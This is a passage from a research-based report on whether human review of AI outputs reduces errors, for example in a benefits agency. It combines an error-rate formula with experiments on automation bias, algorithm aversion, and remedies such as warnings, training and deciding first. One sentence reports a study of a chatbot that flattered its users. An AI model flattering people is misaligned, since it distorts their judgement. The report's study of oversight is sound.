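For a decision with two possible answers, such as "refuse" or "pay", three figures determine whether review helps. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is then:

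*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors that the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors that she adds.

Suppose an agency's system is wrong in 5% of cases, and its reviewer catches half of the errors but overturns 4% of the correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 50 errors and she misses 25 of them. She also overturns 38 of the 950 correct outputs. The agency ends up with 63 errors, compared with 50 if no one had reviewed the outputs, even though most managers would probably consider her record decent.

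Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer removes more errors than she adds:

*ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*

Dividing both sides by *ef* gives *d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*. For a system that errs 5% of the time, the right-hand side is 19, so the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. The reviewer in the example is only 12.5 times as likely. If she still overturned 4% of correct outputs, she would have to catch more than 76% of the errors for her review to help.

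Solving the same condition for the system's error rate gives *e* > *f*/(*d* + *f*). The reviewer in the example improves any system that errs more than 7.4% of the time and makes any more accurate system worse. A review that was worthwhile when an agency bought its model can therefore become harmful after the developer improves the model, even if the caseworkers work as before.

Review reduces errors exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. An agency could check this without knowing any of the three figures, by having a senior colleague re-examine a sample of last month's overrides and count how many were right.

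Errors are rarely equally bad, though the calculation so far treats them as if they were. At the benefits agency, a missed error means an eligible family loses its housing support, while a wrongly rejected flag means the agency pays somebody who doesn't qualify. If the agency considers the first five times as bad as the second, the 25 errors caught in the example count for 125 and outweigh the 38 added. A review that raises the error rate can therefore still be worthwhile, but the agency has to state which errors it wants to avoid and how many of the other kind it will accept in exchange.

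The formula also covers only the outputs that a reviewer sees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people who work with automated systems act on incorrect advice and overlook problems that the system fails to flag. The agency's caseworkers see only flagged claims, so they cannot correct the model when it misses a claim it should have flagged.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

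*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the benefits agency's situation. Between May and July 2025, the researchers tested 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles from nonprofit organisations that help people apply for food assistance and other benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the food assistance rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance and varied the share of correct ones from 53% to 100%.

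Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right, while those who saw the chatbot's suggestions averaged 70%. But wrong suggestions lowered accuracy. On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, those who worked alone got 38% right, those who saw a correct suggestion got 72.9%, and those who saw a wrong one got 18.5%.

In the formula, *d* was 18.5% and *f* was 27.1%. If these caseworkers had been reviewing the chatbot's answers, they would have reduced the number of errors only if the chatbot had been wrong more than 59% of the time.

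Automation bias explains only part of this. Caseworkers shown wrong suggestions got 82% of the 35 questions wrong, while the control group, which had no chatbot, got 62% wrong. The suggestions therefore account for about 20 of the 82 percentage points. The rest is a lack of knowledge, since most of these questions were hard. On easy questions, wrong suggestions caused most of the errors. The control group answered three-quarters of those correctly, and a wrong suggestion cut that share by about two-thirds.

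The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. With a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time, they scored 76%, about 20 points less than if they had accepted every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers may have trusted the chatbot both too much and too little because they couldn't tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. The correlation between the chatbot's accuracy and their estimates of it was only 0.04. They reported following it about 70% of the time, and how often they agreed with it did not depend significantly on its quality.

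A housing benefit caseworker might do a good deal better than these participants, who advise clients on a dozen or more programmes and don't decide claims, so they know less about any single programme than an eligibility officer would. Gosciak and colleagues also asked them not to use Google or other tools, whereas a caseworker could look up the rule. The median answer took under 40 seconds, and 37% of participants failed a difficult test of whether they were reading carefully. The researchers kept the inattentive participants in their main results because they thought divided attention resembled working conditions, which seems fair for a profession that handles 30 files a day.

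### Doctors and wrong advice

Most of the other experiments come from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with an established diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the doctors whose recommendations had no planted errors.

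The difference is probably larger for the cases with incorrect advice. Three of the first group's six cases had correct advice, and if both groups of doctors did equally well on those, the whole gap comes from the other three, where it would be about twice as large. The doctors did not have to look at the recommendations.

Researchers can find out how many people change their minds after bad advice by recording their judgements before the advice arrives. A drop in the group's score doesn't show this. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate and gave a final answer. They switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38.

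So the advice left the experts with nine fewer correct answers overall, although they rarely changed their answers to follow it. The rate of harmful switches was about 7% with or without time pressure, but when experts switched under time pressure, their answers ended up further from the truth. The paper gives only descriptive statistics for this part because there were so few switches, and a difference of nine could easily be due to chance.

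The most frequently quoted figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, respectively.

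With the results of the two experiments that report accuracy after right and wrong suggestions separately, the formula gives these break-even points:

| Reviewers | Share of wrong suggestions they corrected (*d*) | Share of correct suggestions after which they still answered wrongly (*f*) | Review lowers the error rate only if the system errs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, 35 mostly hard questions (Gosciak and colleagues) | 18.5% | 27.1% | 59% of the time |
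| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% of the time |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% of the time |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% of the time |

Agencies should not copy these numbers into a form. Both experiments offered more than two possible answers, so some participants who rejected a wrong suggestion will have picked another wrong answer, which lowers *d*. The radiologists' system was simulated, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the results measure how people respond to supposed AI advice and can't be applied directly to practice. The simulated system was also wrong in 12 of 40 suggestions, a far higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate. It's unclear whether this raised or lowered the share of errors the radiologists caught.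 If frequent errors made them more alert, they would catch a smaller share in ordinary work, where errors are rare.

The order of the rows is more informative than the values. Experience halved the error rate at which radiologists began to be useful as reviewers, and a smaller study published in 2025 also suggests that experience helps. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless feature as suspicious. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these false marks as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced ones stayed at 19.

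Each group had so few readers that one unusually stubborn specialist could account for much of the result. Experience also did not help everywhere. Among the Los Angeles caseworkers, years in the job were only weakly related to accuracy, perhaps because caseworkers seldom find out whether their advice was right.

### When the system is better than its reviewer

Experiments with wrong suggestions show what happens when a system errs, but an agency also needs to know how well a person and a system perform together across all cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how most agencies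 arrange review.

People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. An agency that introduces a model and keeps its caseworkers can therefore expect better decisions than before, but it can't assume that the caseworkers improve on the model. A template entry about human review normally implies that they do.

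The result depended mostly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, each with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People who identified birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its suggestions.

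Vaccaro and colleagues' proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion. This hypothesis fits the later results from Los Angeles, where caseworkers who knew only half of the answers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a poor one. It also fits the condition derived above, because reviewers need to know the subject to overturn wrong outputs much more often than correct ones.

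The pooled results varied widely between experiments, so the averages don't predict how any particular office will do. The experiments also predate today's language models, which are better at many tasks than the systems people used in 2020. If anything, that makes the unfavourable case more common. One example is the trial with 50 American doctors in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to a language model scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it.

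Agencies may still have reason to keep a reviewer where the model scores higher. The experiments used cases with a known answer and gave people and AI much the same material, whereas a caseworker may have the landlord's letter that the model never received. She is then better at judging that claim, even if she is worse on average. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that some decisions need a person for legal, ethical or safety reasons. They also suggest giving people and AI the parts of a task that each does best, but only three of the 106 experiments used a fixed division of that kind.

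### People who reject good advice

Reviewers can be sceptical of an AI system and still fail to prevent discrimination, so reducing automation bias would not solve the whole problem. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, found this in a large experiment in 2023. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, which involved 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

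The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as "applicants", who did timed addition and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, and were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The last third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly.

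The professionals knew which kind of AI they had. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to gender and nationality. Even so, this group followed its AI as often as the others followed the fair AI, and its choices shifted in favour of Germans and of men.

It is less clear how much their decisions shifted on gender. Without AI, the professionals had slightly favoured women. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a conference paper on the experiment, describes the result with the generic AI as discrimination against women. The main text of the longer report describes it as less discrimination against men, with a bias against women only among male professionals. Under either description, the overseers did not filter out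 the bias they had been warned about.

However, the professionals weren't deferring to the AI. When an AI gave its strongest possible recommendation, rating one applicant two grades above the other, they followed it 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. This cost them money. Bankers with the generic AI earned 110 points on average and would have earned 120 by always following it. They did no better than colleagues without AI, whose results were about the same as choosing at random.

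Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a system's advice even when it is good. Their own preferences influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one. In interviews afterwards, participants considered themselves better than AI at judging individual cases. They also put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for more guidance on when to override the AI.

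The task was artificial, because banks don't base loans on only six facts and a game. The professionals also had little to add, because they saw the same facts as the AI. But the experiment shows a problem that the error formula leaves out. Each recommendation of a man over a woman may be defensible, and the discrimination appears only across hundreds of choices, so a reviewer who sees one pair at a time has no wrong output to catch.

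Some people accept advice selectively, which is harder to detect than accepting or rejecting all of it. Gaudeul and colleagues cite several studies of this, including work by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc on decisions in the public sector. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's first experiment, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more inclined to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

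If caseworkers behaved like this, their overall figures could still look excellent. Suppose they caught 90% of the wrong flags for most claimants, but only 40% for a minority that makes up a tenth of claimants. If wrong flags were spread evenly, the agency would measure a catch rate of 85%. That average would not show that a wrongly flagged claimant from the minority was six times as likely to be refused. The agency would notice only if it calculated *d* and *f* separately for each group.

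Research in real offices also gives little support to the idea that officials obey the computer. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Thea Snow interviewed frontline officials who used algorithmic tools. They most often combined the tool with their own judgement, less often ignored it, and rarely deferred to it. These are the officials' own accounts and should be treated with caution. The Los Angeles caseworkers had a poor sense of their chatbot's accuracy, and officials who defer without noticing will say they used their own judgement. Still, Snow's finding suggests that an agency shouldn't assume automation bias among its own staff.

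### What an override rate can show

Officials' behaviour shows up in the override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that they reject or change. Using the same symbols as before, this rate is *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*. It can be low for reasons unrelated to bias, so a very low rate does not prove that people are rubber-stamping.

The most benign explanation for a low override rate is that the system is seldom wrong, so even a perfect reviewer would rarely override it. Reviewers can also see errors but not be free to act on them. In Poland's employment service, some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, so advisers would have had a low rate even if they had all distrusted the algorithm. Reviewers may also lack the one document they need to spot an error. And some corrections are not logged, for example when a caseworker fixes a wrong income figure and runs the model again.

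A high rate of rejected recommendations is no more reassuring than a low one. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment rejected 45% of even the strongest recommendations, and doing so improved neither their earnings nor the fairness of their choices.

The override rate becomes much more useful once an agency has an independent estimate of the system's error rate, for instance from fully re-examining a random sample of claims. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of outputs they override, so *d* can be at most the override rate divided by *e*. If 60 of the benefits agency's 600 weekly flags are wrong and caseworkers override 12, they catch no more than 20% of the errors, and fewer if some of the 12 were correct flags. The agency can then tell that the review doesn't work, but not why. It needs to know the reason, because hiring more caseworkers won't help if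 the obstacle is a manager who dislikes overrides.

Automation bias is hard to prove after the event, because someone has to show that the reviewer would have decided differently without the system's suggestion and that the different decision would have been right. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for some tasks nobody can say with confidence what the unbiased outcome would have been. In hiring, for example, the developer and the deployer may define fairness differently, so a reviewer who follows one definition will appear biased by the other. Laux and Ruschemeier think that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove that bias occurred or that an oversight arrangement encourages it.

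The distinction matters more to a claimant in court than to an agency filling in a form, because the agency needs to know how many wrong refusals reviewers miss and doesn't need to prove anyone's state of mind.

### Which answers on the forms hold up

The weakest answer is the benefits agency's original sentence about the caseworker, which the project manager used to lower the risk from high to medium. Based on the experimental evidence, a review like this could remove most of the errors, remove only a few, or add new ones. Without figures for *d* and *f*, the answer doesn't justify changing the rating in either direction.

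"Experienced caseworkers" is a somewhat better answer, because experience made radiologists harder to mislead. But even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong, and caseworkers can be experienced without ever learning how their past decisions turned out. The value of stating that reviewers are "aware of automation bias" depends on whether warnings and training change what people do, and there is separate evidence on that.

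A FRIA has a serious problem if it names individual review as the safeguard against discrimination. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, discriminatory advice influenced professionals as much as fair advice did, despite the warning. An agency that relies on caseworkers to catch discrimination should at least add a regular comparison of outcomes between groups, done by someone who sees all the decisions.

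Other answers don't depend on anyone's ability to spot errors, so the experiments give no reason to doubt them. An assessment might state that a named manager can switch the model off, that the system keeps a log of overrides, or that a claimant can put her case to an official with the power to change the decision. These arrangements are valuable because reviewers will miss some errors. Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision at Level III is valuable too, because it ensures that someone can be asked for reasons, provided that nobody treats it as a guarantee of fewer mistakes.

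The agency's more detailed answer, with its nine caseworkers and its trial, also holds up fairly well. The caseworkers caught 32 of 40 known errors, far more than the participants in Los Angeles or the radiologists did, which is plausible because they had the whole file and an average of 25 minutes. But the answer doesn't say how often caseworkers reject correct flags. If 60 flags a week are wrong, catching 80% of them prevents 48 wrong refusals. The other 540 flags are right, and if caseworkers reject more than 48 of those, or about 9%, the agency makes more mistakes in total than the model would have made alone. The agency may still prefer that outcome, because it considers an eviction worse than an overpayment, but the form should include the number of correct flags rejected. The agency could get it from the same two-week trial by having a second caseworker re-examine the claims that the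 first one approved against the model's advice.

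## Whether warnings, training and explanations reduce automation bias

A remedy for automation bias should raise *d*, the share of the system's errors that reviewers catch, by more than it raises *f*, the share of correct outputs they overturn. To do that, it has to help reviewers tell errors from correct outputs, because making them more suspicious of everything raises both shares. At the benefits agency, 60 of the 600 weekly flags are wrong. If caseworkers became ten percentage points more likely to reject any flag, they would catch six more errors each week and overturn 54 more correct flags.

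Researchers have tested the remedies named in laws and templates, as well as several others, but often on students or online workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the experiments it collected and none in four. All four involved experts doing tasks from their own field, and three more experiments with such experts found only weak evidence of bias. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. An office with careful staff may therefore have less bias to remove than these experiments suggest.

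### Warnings

A warning should prompt reviewers to check outputs they would otherwise accept. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had 175 students sort pictures of tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on the ten that had one particular mix of cells. Students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of those ten samples, compared with 20% for students who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for students who had read nothing about accuracy. The groups did about equally well on the other samples, so the warning helped students catch the AI's errors without making them noticeably more likely to reject its correct advice.

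Only the gap between the first group and the third was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the assisted task. By then the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more, while those who knew about the 20% stayed cautious. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also helped. In a third experiment, students with a warning and an AI still made more errors than students with no AI.

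Other warnings have been less effective. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot, but none made them less susceptible to its advice. One proposed reason is that people readily believe a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer two logic questions and estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered, saw advice from a language model, and answered again. A disclaimer urging them to verify the advice improved their choices about when to follow it on the logic questions, but not on the jar estimates.

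These results make sense if warnings work mainly when people can see the error by looking again. Any student who looked carefully at the cells could see that the AI was wrong. A warning might likewise help a caseworker spot a misplaced decimal point, but it probably wouldn't help her notice a mistake in applying a benefit rule she doesn't know.

Awareness of the AI's errors is also a weak safeguard on its own. When Vicente and Matute asked the students to estimate the AI's error rate, the uninformed group came closest to the true figure of 17%, yet it had followed the wrong advice most. The agency would probably do better to tell caseworkers "one flag in ten was wrong last month" than to put "this flag may be wrong" on every screen, but it would have to measure the error rate first.

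### Training

Training should teach reviewers where a system fails and how to recognise those failures, but there is little evidence that it reduces automation bias. The 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically, and planted errors still lowered their scores. About 70% of them consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, although they were free not to. The trial had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped, but it does show that such a course isn't sufficient protection for an organisation to rely on.

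Knowledge of the subject seems to help a little. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors answered incorrectly 66% of the time and online participants 75.5% of the time. When the AI gave written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

Practice on the system's mistakes is more promising than a lecture about bias. Vicente and Matute cite experiments in which people who saw a system fail early on followed its advice less afterwards, though they can also become too reluctant to use it. The agency's two-day course includes 20 claims that the model wrongly flagged. It should also include correct flags, because a course made up only of failures teaches caseworkers to reject every flag. Caseworkers should be tested on both kinds of flag before and after the course. Nine caseworkers who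 each review 14 claims a day would complete 252 fewer reviews while attending.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations help a reviewer when checking them against the file is easier than doing the task from scratch. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. A caseworker can quickly check "The March payslip shows £2,400", but "This claim resembles earlier refusals" leaves her to assess the whole claim herself.

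An explanation that people can't easily check may just make them agree more. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice, from a bare overall verdict to a detailed breakdown with written explanations. The share of cases in which participants relied on the advice appropriately rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but participants did not get better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed both more often, and the share rose because more of the advice was right than wrong.

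The same thing could happen at the benefits agency. If explanations made caseworkers ten percentage points more likely to accept any flag, they would overturn 54 fewer correct flags and miss six more wrong ones each week. The agency would make 48 fewer mistakes a week. A manager who looked only at accuracy would call the explanations an improvement, even though six more eligible families would lose their housing support each week.

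*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect. It also describes research in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Vicente and Matute cite a pooled analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

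Reviewers may like explanations even if these do not reduce automation bias. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants valued the explanations. Eye-tracking data showed that they spent more time looking at them and correspondingly less time looking at the shift plan they had to judge. They accepted about as many suggestions as before and were no more confident. The paper concludes that the explanation reassured people instead of giving them evidence to weigh.

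Showing people the AI's scores has done no better. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Adding the AI's similarity score, as a percentage, did not improve their decisions, whether they saw it every time or only on request. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting the language model's least certain words affected reliance less than the other two interventions did.

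In public administration, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions in an experiment on parole. However, the experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which counts agreement with correct advice as well as wrong advice.

An explanation could also include reasons why the system's answer might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which such reasons reduced over-reliance more than reasons in the answer's favour. The agency's screen could list the facts that support paying a claim next to those that support refusing it.

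### Deciding before seeing the answer

A reviewer who forms a view before seeing the system's answer has something to compare it with. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group chose before seeing an AI's recommendation and could then revise their choice. Another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Half of the 12 recommendations were deliberately misleading.

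When the advice was misleading, trainees who had decided first chose the same plan as the experts, for the same reason, 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. Those who decided first did about as well as trainees without AI. The advice-first group was prompted to reread the scenario and reconsider, but this evidently did not undo the effect of the recommendation. When the advice was good, the two groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%.

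In the error formula, deciding first raised *d* by 16 points and *f* by one, which would lower the error rate above which review helps from 48% to 39%. The effect on *f* is uncertain, though, because Yan's confidence interval includes a drop in accuracy of roughly 12 points under good advice. At the benefits agency, a 16-point rise in *d* would mean reviewers catch about ten more wrong flags a week, while a 12-point rise in *f* would mean they reject about 65 more correct ones. The trainees also received misleading advice half the time, which may have made them warier than people who rarely see an error.

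Deciding before seeing the AI's opinion had no clear benefit in a trial where the advice was mostly good. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors catch more of them by deciding first or by seeing the AI's opinion first.

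It does report that doctors who decided first took 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds when the analysis left out six who had not followed the procedure. Only the 92-second difference was statistically significant. At 600 claims a week, the same delays would add between 9.5 and 15 hours, or up to half of a caseworker's time.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI's supposedly independent analysis seemed to draw on the answers doctors had pasted in. An agency that has caseworkers decide first should therefore finalize the model's output before they enter their view. Otherwise, the output may match their view because the model was given it as input.

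Some designs save time by showing the AI's answer only when it contradicts the reviewer's. Kokje and colleagues tested this with 86 people. Participants accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of decisions, compared with 2.1% when the advice was visible from the start. But in another 1.9% of decisions, they had already made the same mistake as the AI, so no alert appeared. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two designs. If alerts appear only on disagreement, an agency will get no warning when a caseworker and the model misread irregular wages in the same way.

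An AI's errors can still sway people who have already made an initial judgement. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment published in 2025, participants gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's verdict and a heatmap of the image. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points.

### Friction and required reasons

Cognitive forcing functions slow a reviewer down when she might otherwise click through. They may require her to decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice, ask for it, or consider an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs with two kinds of simple explanation among 199 people. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than people who don't. Kokje and colleagues point out that the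 results combine several designs, so it is hard to tell which one worked.

In a later experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, however, three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants, particularly those who don't enjoy demanding thought (*AI Watchdog*). Such steps may therefore be least useful to the reviewers who most need them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also notes that the steps that reduce over-reliance most tend to be the ones people find frustrating.

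The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. The result supports asking caseworkers for a written reason whether they accept or reject a flag, so that rejecting one doesn't take more effort than accepting it.

But a reviewer can copy the reason along with the answer. Yan's trainees had to choose a reason every time, and when they saw misleading advice first, they reproduced both its plan and its reason in 46.8% of cases. They chose from a list, but having to write a reason might have made them think harder, or they might have pasted one in. The agency could ask reviewers for a fact from the claimant's file that the flag does not mention, which is harder to copy from the screen.

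Withholding the answer is a stronger form of friction. Bo and colleagues had the language model give guidance without stating its answer outright. People relied on their own judgement more successfully in both tasks, but took significantly longer.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps to the extent that the two reviewers miss different errors. In the agency's trial, caseworkers missed a fifth of the known errors. If a second caseworker also missed a fifth, independently of the first, together they would miss one in 25, and wrong refusals would fall from 12 a week to between two and three. If the same screen misled both of them, they might miss the same 12. Either way, the second reading would take another 250 hours a week, so the agency would have to double its team of nine.

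The best large trial in this area, run by Swedish researchers, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each image. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, and took 44% less reading work. Cancers found between screenings were no more frequent with AI. A hospital could reasonably conclude that AI can take over some of a second reader's work, but the trial did not measure how many AI-induced errors a second person would catch.

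An agency that pays for a second reviewer should at least hide the flag and the first caseworker's decision from that person, so that the second review is independent. It could have only a random sample of claims reviewed twice, which would cost much less and also let it estimate what the first reviewers miss.

### Loss of skill

All these remedies depend on the reviewer's own expertise. If long use of AI weakens that expertise, a review process that works at first may fail years later.

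The best measurements of how routine AI use affects doctors' work without it come from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. A Polish study published in 2025 looked at examinations that experienced doctors did without AI. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into routine use. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them could explain part of the fall.

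Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
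| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first period and the last, so the study found no clear loss or gain of skill. But it could have missed a real loss. Within the margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen to about 23% or risen to about 31%, and a fall to 23% would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

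The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would not help the benefits agency much, since it plans to keep its model. The results about spotting growths on a screen also may not apply to caseworkers, whose skill is knowing the rules and asking claimants the right questions.

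People can also learn to repeat a system's mistakes. After Vicente and Matute switched off their AI, students who had known nothing about its accuracy still misclassified 19% of the samples it used to get wrong. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, published in December 2024, found that people's own judgements became more biased as they worked with a biased AI, and that they underestimated its influence on them. These experiments were short, so they don't show what happens over years.

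The agency could check for both problems by giving each caseworker a few claims a month without revealing whether the model had flagged them. A falling score on these claims would show that the caseworker's skill was declining, and the practice might help preserve it.

### What a form can record

The list below ranks remedies by the strength of the evidence that they help reviewers catch more wrong outputs without rejecting many more correct ones. The differences between the middle-ranked remedies are small.

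| Remedy | Evidence | What a form can record |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Large gain under misleading advice in one randomised trial; no overall gain in two others | The order of steps, which system logs can confirm |
| Specific warning | Fewer errors among students on an easy visual task; other warnings had mixed results | The wording and the error rate it states |
| Friction | One positive experiment and one failure | The required steps, though not whether people think during them |
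| Second reviewer | Plausible if independent; no direct test against AI-induced errors | The number of reviewers and what each one sees |
| Training | No comparison with untrained reviewers | Course dates and attendance, very easily |
| Explanations | Many tests, often with more agreement but no better judgement | That the feature exists, very easily |

Training and explanations rank lowest among the remedies, yet they are among the easiest to record and the most asked about on official forms. Canada's questionnaire asks whether staff receive training on automation bias and whether the system can give reasons for its outputs. It does not ask whether an officer forms a view before seeing those outputs. A department can answer yes to both questions with a course register and a product manual, neither of which shows how its officers decide.

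It would be almost as easy for a template to ask, "Does the reviewer record a provisional decision before the system's output appears?" An auditor could check the answer against the log's timestamps. If a senior colleague re-examined some of the cases in which reviewers changed their minds, the agency would also learn whether the system's output was correcting caseworkers' errors or causing new ones.

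## Whether people can keep up with AI agents

A caseworker can record her own view first only if the system produces one output per claim and then waits for her. An AI agent carries out a task through a chain of actions, many of which take effect immediately.

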